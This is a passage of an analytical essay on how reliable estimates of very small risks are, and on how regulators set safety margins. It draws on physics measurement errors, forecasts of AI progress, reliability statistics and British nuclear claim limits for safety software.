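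In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff studied how often estimates miss by more than their stated uncertainty allows. The blog Overcoming Bias gives their main figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% were off by more than their 98% confidence intervals allowed, when only 2% should have been. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share of such misses ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

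Physicists were typically off by a factor of three to seven at the 2% level. Safety margins depend more on how often larger misses occur. Alexander Shlyakhter (1994) found that in physical measurements the share of misses larger than x standard errors falls roughly as e^(−x), much more slowly than it would under a normal distribution.

| Size of miss, in standard errors | Expected share, normal distribution | Share under Shlyakhter's rule | Relative error |
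|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 55 | 290 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 150 | 12,000 |

*Not Normal* (2017), by the physicist David Bailey, covers a much larger dataset of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, chemistry and toxicology. Disagreements of five standard errors were up to 100,000 times more common than a normal distribution implies. The results fitted Student's t-distributions, often with much heavier tails than the one in the earlier river example.

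Errors in scientific measurements are the clearest evidence that relative error grows as stated probabilities shrink, because the comparison covers many estimates of the same kind at several levels of rarity. The estimates also come from people who measure things professionally. The errors usually come from a mistake or an unknown influence on the experiment that the error bar leaves out. However, these people were measuring quantities, not estimating the chance of a disaster. The same problem can affect an analyst who derives a tiny probability from a normal distribution of loads or temperatures, but not one who counts failures directly.

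By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal in no more than about one in 3.5 million experiments. Few of them believe the real chance of a mistake is that small, so the convention works as a safety margin against errors the calculation leaves out.

### Small estimates that held up

Some estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. When Britain's National Lottery began in 1994, players chose six numbers out of 49, so each ticket had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. The figure follows from counting the combinations, and each draw tested it on tens of millions of tickets.

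Even accurate odds for a single lottery ticket do not reliably predict how many people will win. Players bought about 70 million tickets for the draw on 14 January 1995, so there should have been about five winners if they had picked their numbers independently. There were 133, because many people had chosen the same pattern on the ticket. Anyone who had calculated the chance of 133 winners from the odds for each ticket, assuming independence, would have got a number that was far too small. Fraud can also make the odds wrong. Eddie Tipton, who worked in security for an American lottery association, secretly altered the software that drew the numbers so that he could predict them on certain dates. This made a 2010 jackpot with official odds of one in 10.9 million much easier for him to win, though it hardly changed other players' chances.

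Estimates of airliner safety depend more on a long record than on a formula. Price's rough figures are 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights. If this estimate were ten times too low, there would be more than 30 accidents a year, which everyone would notice. Investigators also study each crash and many near misses, so airlines learn about dangers that have not yet killed anyone. The record is less useful for a new design, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

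Large asteroid impacts are too rare for astronomers to measure their frequency by waiting for them, but it can be estimated in two largely separate ways. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon, which have accumulated over billions of years, or they can count asteroids through telescopes and calculate how often one should hit. For large asteroids the two methods agree to within a factor of a few, even though an object a kilometre across hits Earth only about once in 500,000 years. Estimates for small asteroids have been less reliable. After a 20-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, Peter Brown and colleagues concluded that objects tens of metres across may hit up to ten times as often as telescope counts suggested.

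People also overestimate rare events. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how many people die each year from various causes. Participants underestimated the most common causes and greatly overestimated the rarest, putting deaths from botulism about 100 times too high. Horse-race bettors make a similar mistake. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) found that people who backed horses at odds of 100 to one or more in American races lost 61% of their stakes, compared with 23% for bets on horses picked at random. This implies that bettors thought these horses were roughly twice as likely to win as they really were.

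These studies are consistent with the claim that relative error grows as probabilities shrink, since an estimate of botulism deaths that is 100 times too high also has a large relative error. But they show that the error can be in the safe direction, with people overestimating the risk. The direction seems to depend on the situation. Participants tend to overestimate a rare cause of death when it is vivid, while analysts who add up the failures they have thought of tend to underestimate the total risk because they leave out the failures they haven't thought of.

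Estimates of small risks have been most reliable where people understand the mechanism, have many trials and get quick feedback, though few cases have all three. Lotteries do. Airliners have many trials and quick feedback, while asteroid estimates rest on a well-understood mechanism and use the Moon's long record of impacts in place of feedback. The Shuttle had too few flights to support a risk estimate of one in 100,000, and its managers disregarded the feedback from damaged seals. Reactors are in between, because analysts understood the machinery well and had plenty of data on pumps and valves, but very little on floods and operators' mistakes.

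The examples are a biased sample. Writers remember the Shuttle managers' estimate because a Shuttle exploded, while a poor estimate for a system that happened to survive attracts little attention. Particle colliders, for example, have run safely for decades, but they probably would have done so even if the risk had been one in a million per year. This bias affects the physics data less, because Bailey included both good and bad measurements.

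### Forecasts about AI

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a safety margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. For AI, that record is short and mostly concerns what models can do.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 7–20% to AI's actual results on three standard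 tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and experts 21–44%.

An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence. The other three surprises add less evidence than they seem to, because all four happened when AI improved faster than people expected. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

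Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. This is a weakness of scoring forecasts of rare events, because a rule that treats every catastrophe as impossible will score very well until one occurs.

People who followed AI more closely made better forecasts a few years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and already expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They expected 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the result was 82%, and 88% on a programming test, where it was 81%. Their forecasts of AI's consequences were less accurate. AI companies' revenue was almost twice the forecast,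 while the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was less than a third of the forecast. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

Experts who underestimate a technology's capabilities can also underestimate its risks. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but according to the institute, a model had done it by April 2025. The experts' own reasoning therefore implied a yearly risk of 1.5%, five times their original estimate.

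The most striking recent surprises are in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from the institute's long-running AI panel, asked 277 experts when AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

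The 2027 forecasts may still turn out to be technically correct. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question requires official recognition of the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. He gave a 2% chance for 2027, largely for this reason, and 40% for 2030. A small probability in a survey may therefore reflect the rules of the question more than any view about AI.

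Just before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035, though many had not updated their forecasts recently, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports that Claude had put the chance of such an effort succeeding within a particular 40-day window at 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and had called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude did not consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. People shared this forecast because it was wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. In the week after the announcement, the market price for a solution before 2028 to P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an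 overreaction.

Few of these forecasts involved probabilities below 1%. Estimates of AI catastrophe do, but they are still untested. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability by 2030 as 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The estimate is about twelve times higher in the rapid scenario, and forecasters have repeatedly misjudged the speed of progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a recent example. In a survey that ended in May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI models would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, a model had reached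 3.1 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began.

There is also no obvious way to tell whose catastrophe estimates deserve the most trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. Forecasts of smaller disasters may be testable sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, which is high enough that a series of similar forecasts could show within a few years whether experts' estimates tend to be too high or too low.

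## How much margin a given amount of doubt requires

Past errors show that estimates of small risks can be far too low, but a regulator still has to choose a margin. How to calculate it depends on what people know about the possible error. An expert may offer only a single claim and their confidence in it, such as 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. An analyst may be able to describe the full range of probabilities they find credible. A regulator may know how widely estimates for similar systems differ from the true values.

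### A claim and the doubt about it

Engineers sometimes allow for doubt by trying to prove more than they need. Suppose an engineer needs to show that a protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. They collect evidence until they are 99% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000, and then treat the once-in-1,000 figure as certain. Assessors of the software for Britain's Sizewell B reactor seem to have reasoned like this at one stage. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out the conditions under which this reasoning is sound.

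Write y for the claimed upper bound and x for the *doubt*, the probability that the claim is false. If the expert says nothing more, the cautious course is to assume the worst that fits their statement. When the claim is true, the system's failure probability is exactly y. When the claim is false, the system fails every time. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

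The last term is tiny, so the result is roughly the claim plus the doubt. For the engineer, it is just over 1%, ten times the figure they wanted to use. Their hundredfold margin does not help, because the 1% doubt alone is above the limit. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a claim of one in 10,000 to safely use a figure of one in 1,000.

The next table applies the formula to two limits.

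| Margin between limit and claim | Confidence needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Confidence needed for a limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.95% | 99.99995% |
| 10 | 99.91% | 99.99991% |
| 100 | 99.901% | 99.999901% |
| Unlimited (a claim of zero risk) | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

However large the margin, the expert's doubt must be smaller than the limit, so a limit of one in a million requires doubt below one in a million. Raising the margin from two to infinity only doubles the doubt allowed. An expert who is 99.9% sure that a risk is below one in a trillion can justify an upper bound of only about one in 1,000.

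A limit on a failure probability therefore means little unless regulators also specify how confident someone must be that a system meets it. Bishop and colleagues found that safety standards generally left this out. One widely used standard sets bands of failure probability for software and other systems, but gives no guidance on how much evidence would justify a given level of confidence that a system belongs in its band.

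The bound is Ord and colleagues' formula with the chance of catastrophe after an argument failure set to 100%. That assumption is usually much too pessimistic. If the engineer could be sure that the system fails at most one time in 100 even when the claim is false, the worst case would be about one in 9,000, and they could safely use one in 1,000.

### What a short test adds

A modest number of tests can rule out the worst possibilities. In the main example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, a rate of 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0105, or 21 times the claimed rate. After 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.00057, only 15% above the claimed rate.

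The improvement is so large because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. After 50 clean tests, the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about one time in 50, which is often enough to matter but still gives it a better than one-in-three chance of passing all 50. In general, n clean tests divide the doubt's contribution by about 2.7n.

Tests can therefore help even with very low limits. Suppose the limit is one in a million and an expert is 99% confident in a claim of one in ten million. Just over 4,100 tests without a failure would bring the worst case below the limit, while someone relying on testing alone would need about three million under the rule of three. Most of the difference comes from the expert's earlier confidence, which 4,100 tests barely check. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands, 100 times as often as the expert claims, would have a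 96% chance of passing them all.

Like the rule of three, these results assume that tests are realistic and failures are reliably recognised, and doubt about these assumptions matters too. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the test equipment cannot detect failures, whether or not the expert's claim is true. The chance that the claim is false and the test worthless is then one in 100,000. If the system always fails in that case, this possibility alone makes the risk ten times the limit.

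No amount of testing can bring the worst case below y, because the formula sets the chance of failure at exactly y whenever the claim is true. The worst case can be lower if the expert thinks the system may have no faults. Suppose the expert is again 99% confident in a claim of one in 2,000, but that 99% includes 90% confidence that the system is fault-free. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst-case chance of failure is about 0.00003, compared with 0.0005 for an expert without that belief.

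### Averaging over the credible range

An expert who can describe a range of credible probabilities can use an average instead of the worst case. Risk analysts often use a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the uncertain probability follows a bell curve. The true probability is equally likely to be above or below the distribution's median. The mean, which is the average of all possible values weighted by their credibility, is always higher than the median.

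ReliaWiki's *Lognormal Distribution Functions*, an engineering reference, gives a formula for the mean which implies that

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the probability's natural logarithm. The analyst is 95% sure that the true probability lies below the 95th percentile, which is e^(1.645σ) times the median. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, σ is 1.4 and the mean is 2.7 times the median.

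| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Chance that the truth is below the mean | Share of the mean from the highest 5% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76% | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 92% | 88% |

The second column gives the margin needed when an analyst reports the median probability but the regulator cares about the average. Doubling the analyst's uncertainty in orders of magnitude, from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100, raises the margin from 2.7 to 50.

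The average probability can be far smaller than the worst-case bound. Suppose an analyst's median estimate is one in a billion and their 95th percentile is one in ten million. The mean is about one in 20 million. If we knew only that the analyst was 95% confident that the probability was at most one in ten million, the worst case would be 5%, a million times higher than the mean.

This reduction depends on how the analyst describes the tail of the distribution, and Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating extreme tails. When the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, more than 60% of the mean comes from values over 1,000 times the median, even though these values have a combined probability of only 0.7% under the curve. An analyst who considered such values impossible would calculate a margin of about 19 instead of 50, and very little evidence could show which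 margin was right.

### Median or mean

Because the mean depends so much on unlikely values, some people prefer the median. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that the risk from out-of-control AI is probably lower than most estimates suggest. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps was, all of which would have to happen for such an AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the group's typical answers gives 18.7%. Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

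Just over half of the results were below 3%. Bates's headline figure, a geometric mean, was 1.6%, while the ordinary average was about 9.6%. A few high results raise an ordinary average much more than a geometric mean. The results lean towards low values because a single low answer can bring the product close to zero, while an answer of 100% leaves it unchanged.

Bates may be right that a low risk is more likely than a high one, but a regulator who has to accept or reject the risk needs the mean risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a technology's risk of catastrophe is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is one in ten. The median risk is one in a million, but the mean is about 4%, so an insurer who set premiums by the median would charge far too little to cover its expected losses.

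Medians also give the wrong total when people add risks together. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, pointed out that nuclear analysts could not correctly calculate a reactor's risk by adding the median probabilities of different accidents, or the risk to society by adding the medians of many reactors. Imagine 100 reactors, each with a 10% chance of a hidden fault. The yearly risk of an accident is one in 100 for a reactor with the fault and one in a million for a reactor without it. Each reactor's median risk is one in a million, so the medians add up to one accident in 10,000 years, while the means correctly add up to about one in ten years.

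Bates's way of combining answers also lowers the result, because it treats each person's views on the six steps as unrelated. Suppose one person gives 20% for every step and another gives 90%. Their overall estimates are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If we draw each step's answer at random from the two people, the average falls to 2.8% and the median to 0.6%. This makes sense if people's errors on different steps are independent, but not if one person is generally too optimistic or the other too pessimistic. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the average was about 17%.

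The median and the rest of the distribution are still useful for deciding what to study. If most of the average comes from a minority of dangerous possibilities, research that shows whether they are real is very valuable. Bates recommends this kind of research and found in the survey that the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

### Limiting wrong approvals

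A regulator who assesses many systems is also more likely to approve those whose risks were underestimated. Similarly, when someone compares several options and picks the one that looks best, it tends to disappoint, because it often looks best partly through luck. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three equally good options, and about two with 30. If risk estimates typically err by a factor of ten, a developer who picks the design with the lowest estimate from three equally risky ones will understate its risk about sevenfold on average, or about a hundredfold with 30 designs.

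The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The 2006 paper showed this with a simulation that contained an error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the numbers but confirmed the pattern.

A pass mark has a similar effect, because a system whose true risk exceeds the limit can pass only if someone has underestimated that risk. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) notes a comparable bias in product testing, where the changes that companies decide to launch often have inflated estimated benefits.

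The margin needed to prevent this depends on how much estimates scatter. Suppose that their errors, measured in powers of ten, follow a normal distribution centred on the truth with standard deviation s. If s is 1, about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. Now consider a system that is ten times over the limit. With a margin of m, it passes only if the estimate is too low by at least 1 + log₁₀ m powers of ten. An error of two standard deviations or more in that direction happens about 2.3% of the time. To keep wrong approvals at that rate, the regulator sets 1 + log₁₀ m equal to 2s, which gives

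m = 10^(2s − 1)

| Scatter of estimates (s) | Typical error | Margin | Chance of rejecting a system ten times below the limit | How far below the limit a system must be to pass 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | factor of 3 | 1 | 2% | 10 times |
| 1 | factor of 10 | 10 | 50% | 1,000 times |
| 2 | factor of 100 | 1,000 | 84% | 10 million times |

The regulator needs no margin to catch systems ten times over the limit when estimates are typically within a factor of three. If estimates are typically off by a factor of 100, it needs a margin of 1,000 and will turn away most systems that are comfortably safe.

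Inspectors who measure physical products use a similar rule. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide, describes a *guard band*, a strip just inside the permitted range where inspectors reject a product even though its measurement is within the limit. If the band is two standard uncertainties wide, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, compared with up to 50% without a band. Applied to powers of ten, this rule gives margins of 10, 100 and 10,000 for the three rows of the table. These are ten times the table's margins because they also guard against systems that are only just over the limit.

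The 2.3% rate applies to a single estimate. If a developer commissioned 30 independent analyses of a system ten times over the limit and submitted only the lowest, the chance of approval would be about 50%. To bring that chance back to 2.3% when s is 1, the regulator would have to raise the margin from 10 to about 150. It would be simpler to require developers to submit every analysis, or to have a new team make a fresh estimate of the chosen design.

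Averaging several analyses reduces the scatter, but only where their errors differ. If s is 2 and the regulator averages the orders of magnitude from four independent analyses, s falls to 1 and the margin falls from 1,000 to 10. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for evaluators who share some of their errors. If the correlation between the analysts' errors is 0.5, the margin with four analyses is still about 145, and adding more analyses cannot bring it below about 67. In Arbuzov's example, the biases of twelve similarly trained evaluators have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would, but it removes most of the random noise, so the panel looks far more reliable than it is.

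### Why a very low estimate needs more correction

The formula for wrong approvals depends on the scatter, not on the size of the estimate. If smaller estimates have more scatter, as they do when analysts extrapolate further into the tail, the margin has to grow. The margin may also have to grow when the scatter stays the same, because an extremely low estimate is more likely to come from a large error if very few systems are that safe.

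Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse takes this into account. They recommend using Bayes' theorem to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of such options, and then comparing the corrected averages. Suppose that the true risks of comparable systems centre on one in 10,000, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and that estimates scatter around the truth by the same amount. The system's corrected median is then halfway, in powers of ten, between its estimate and one in 10,000. The corrected mean is 3.8 times the corrected median.

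| Estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean | Corrected mean divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 3.8 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 38 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 270,000 | 380 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 3,800 |

In this example, reducing the estimate a hundredfold reduces the corrected risk only tenfold. To meet a limit of one in 100,000, a system needs an estimate of about one in 14 million, a margin of 140. To meet a limit of one in a million, it needs an estimate of about one in 1.4 billion, a margin of 1,400. The margin grows tenfold when the limit falls tenfold, even though small estimates are no noisier than large ones.

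### Counting the same doubt twice

A regulator who compares the corrected mean with the limit should not add a margin for errors the correction already covers. If the limit is one in a million, a system with an estimate of one in ten billion passes, because its corrected mean is one in 2.7 million. Adding a tenfold margin would reject it, even though the correction has already multiplied the estimate by 3,800. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about an expert's average failure probability, which already includes chance in the world and the expert's own doubt.

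This objection holds for the doubts that the analyst included in the average, but not for any that were left out. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's remedy, points out that the corrected figure is unbiased only if the earlier beliefs are right. If the true risks of comparable systems centre on one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, every corrected figure in the table is ten times too low. Physicists' error bars often proved too narrow for a similar reason. A second margin makes sense if it covers errors that the average left out, and the regulator should be able to name those errors.

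### When the mechanism is known

The table also shows why margins need not grow when a well-understood mechanism makes the probability small. The correction is large because the estimates are noisy and comparable systems typically have a risk of one in 10,000. The odds of winning a lottery come from counting combinations, so they have almost no scatter, and there is no reason to expect the true chance to be closer to one in 10,000.

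Few safety claims rest on evidence as simple as a count, but claims about very simple software can come close. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who argues that a system's designers may have got it completely right, because its function and design are simple and formal verification supports its correctness. They find this easier to defend than the claim that a system is too complex to be free of faults but almost never fails. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, also thinks sufficiently simple software could be free of faults, though nobody can be certain that it is.

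Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a simple program has no faults and can say nothing about the remaining 1%. The formula from Bishop and colleagues gives a worst-case chance of failure of 1% before testing and about one in 270,000 after 1,000 clean tests, which is much stronger than the tests alone could support. But because of the 1% doubt, meeting a limit of one in a billion would take about 3.7 million clean tests. Someone who appeals to a known mechanism still has to show that it is in place and that nothing can bypass it.

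### What margins cost

A larger margin reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections, as the OIML guide explains. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. In one of the guide's examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded the limit of 100 kilometres per hour before they issue a ticket. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they act only on readings of 107 or more. This margin lies above the limit to protect the driver. A safety regulator puts the margin below the limit because approving a dangerous system is usually worse than rejecting a safe one.

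Rejecting a safe system can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new medical technology would save 1,000 lives a year but has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. A year of extra safety work would cut that chance to one in 100,000. This would prevent 90 deaths on average, but 1,000 people would die because of the delay. If the disaster would kill a billion people, the same work would prevent 90,000 deaths on average and would be worth the delay. The calculation depends on the average probability, so overestimating the risk can lead to a worse decision, just as underestimating it can.

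Corrections for the optimizer's curse can have similar drawbacks. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several of them in simulated experiments where a company tests different versions of a product and picks the best. The uncorrected estimate was the most accurate when the versions differed greatly. When they were nearly equal, choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its performance with another worked better. Berman and colleagues warn that correcting the bias makes estimates noisier, and that overly cautious methods can lead managers to reject a version that would have been an improvement.

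These drawbacks grow with the scatter of the estimates, so reducing the scatter is often better than widening the margin. In the table of wrong approvals, reducing s from 2 to 1 cuts the margin from 1,000 to 10 and the chance of rejecting a system at a tenth of the limit from 84% to 50%. The chance of approving a system at ten times the limit does not rise.

### When only better evidence helps

Whether the margin should grow depends on how far the true risk tends to fall when an estimate falls tenfold. If the true risk also falls tenfold, a constant margin is enough. This happens when every estimate is wrong by the same factor, or when a known mechanism explains why the estimate is so low.

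If the true risk falls by less than the estimate does, the margin has to grow. In the example with typical risks of one in 10,000, a tenfold lower estimate meant only about a threefold lower risk, so each tenfold reduction in the limit required a hundredfold reduction in the estimate. The relation can be much weaker, as it was in the quiz experiments of the 1970s. The margin would then have to be so large that hardly any estimate could meet it.

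If the true risk does not fall at all, the estimate has reached the floor and no margin is large enough. The regulator then needs evidence about the doubt, such as a test that rules out the worst possibilities or a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions.

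## How engineers build margins where probabilities cannot be trusted

The margins calculated so far are all applied to a probability, so someone has to judge how wrong that probability could be. Engineers also use methods that depend less on this judgement. They make structures stronger than necessary, reject claims of very low failure probabilities, add barriers in case others fail, and prescribe how people must do the work.

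### Safety factors

A *safety factor* is the strength of a component divided by the load that engineers expect it to bear. If a beam will carry up to ten tonnes and can bear twenty, its safety factor is two. US rules generally require aircraft structures to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, while European rules for a typical lift require ropes that can hold at least twelve times their load. Extra strength costs more in an aircraft because the aircraft has to carry the added weight on every flight.

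A safety factor does not show how likely failure is. Suppose a beam's average strength is twice the average load, and both follow normal distributions. If their standard deviations are 10% of their averages, the load exceeds the strength about one time in 260,000. If they are 20%, it does so about one time in 79. Engineers who use the same factor in both cases will either waste material in one or accept too much risk in the other. This is a good argument for probabilistic design, in which engineers choose the strength by calculating the chance of failure.

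In 2011, the philosophers of technology Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson asked whether probabilistic design should replace safety factors, and concluded that the two should complement each other. Engineers use safety factors to guard against higher loads and weaker materials than expected, but also against errors in the theory of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human mistakes. Data can support probabilities for loads and materials, but nobody can give a meaningful probability for a way of failing that nobody has thought of. Calculations leave it out, but extra strength may still protect against it.

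In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, preparing for twice the highest predicted yield would have covered the error, even though nobody had foreseen its cause. But a margin helps only if the unforeseen problem affects the quantity that has the margin. A bridge with twice the necessary strength can still fall if a flood washes away the ground under its piers.

### Why this is difficult with software

A safety factor requires that engineers can measure the stress on a component, and that a component which survives one stress will also survive any lower one. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a British study group on nuclear safety, gives the example of a bridge that survives a load of ten tonnes and so will usually survive lighter loads. Software usually has nothing equivalent to "load" or "lighter", and a program that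 handles one input correctly may fail on another that is almost identical.

Changes to software are also less predictable than changes to physical structures. Replacing part of a bridge with a stronger part usually makes the bridge stronger, though engineers have to check that it does not shift stress elsewhere. In software, even a tiny correction can cause a new failure. An American telephone company once made a change to the software in its switches that seemed too small to need testing, and the change cut off long-distance calls along the East Coast for several hours.

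Some properties of software do vary continuously. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects developers of reactor safety software to show that the software has enough spare processor time and stays safe slightly beyond its specified limits. Spare processor time protects against overload, but not against a mistake in the program's logic.

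Physical margins also work best when failure is gradual. A reactor's pressure vessel has no backup, and analysts often cannot calculate a plausible failure rate for such components. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the regulator ONR, instead calls for evidence that the vessel is as free of defects as possible and can tolerate any that remain. The steel should stretch before it breaks, and inspectors should be able to detect defects well before they become dangerous.

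### Claim limits

When engineers cannot add a physical margin, a regulator can restrict how much safety they may claim. Under a *claim limit*, the regulator enforces the floor described earlier by giving designers no credit for calculating a failure probability below a set figure.

The 2023 guide on computers and ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) contain the current British limits. Both help inspectors apply ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The table gives these limits as probabilities of failure on demand. "Diverse" systems do the same job in different ways, for example with different technology.

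| System | Usual limit | Limit with further justification |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based, no robust justification | 3 in 10 | see the next three rows |
| Computer-based, lowest safety class | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Computer-based, middle safety class | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Computer-based, highest safety class | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any technology, without diversity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000, exceptionally |

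A claim limit makes the margin grow automatically as the calculated failure probability shrinks. A single computer-based system gets credit for a failure probability of one in 10,000 at best, so the margin is 100 if the designer calculates one in a million and 100,000 if the designer calculates one in a billion.

The limit for software rests on the regulator's 1991 judgement that nobody could practicably demonstrate a failure probability of one in 100,000 for safety software with the techniques then available. Testing for so low a probability takes too long to be practical. According to Littlewood and colleagues, each simulated emergency for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system took about five minutes. At that rate, demonstrating a failure probability of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 16 days of continuous testing without a failure, one in 10,000 takes 160 days, and one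 in 100,000 takes more than four years. ONR accepts that better software engineering could eventually justify a lower figure.

Common-cause failure, rather than the number of redundant channels, limits the overall reliability of systems of any technology. In 1998 the British nuclear industry generally allowed claims of a one in 100,000 chance of failure for systems with several identical channels, a figure that ONR now accepts only in exceptional cases. ONR's 2026 draft keeps the reasoning about common-cause failure, but its principles on that subject and on software give no figure. The numbers are in the guides.

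Claim limits are crude. An excellent system may get no more credit than one that barely reaches the limit, and its owner may have to pay for a second system that adds little. Designers could also try to get around a limit by combining small claims for many minor systems. ONR therefore tells inspectors that minor computer systems should normally together reduce the estimated frequency of an accident by no more than a factor of about ten.

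### Sizewell B

The licensing of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast, shows what can happen when the evidence does not support the required figure. The station's primary protection system, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, runs the same software on four channels. The extra channels protect against broken components, but a mistake in the software would affect all four.

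The original requirement was that this system fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts considered how the developers had produced and tested the software, and what analysis of the code had found. Bishop and colleagues report that the experts could not agree that this evidence supported the figure with enough confidence, even though the buyer's own assessment had taken about as much work as the development.

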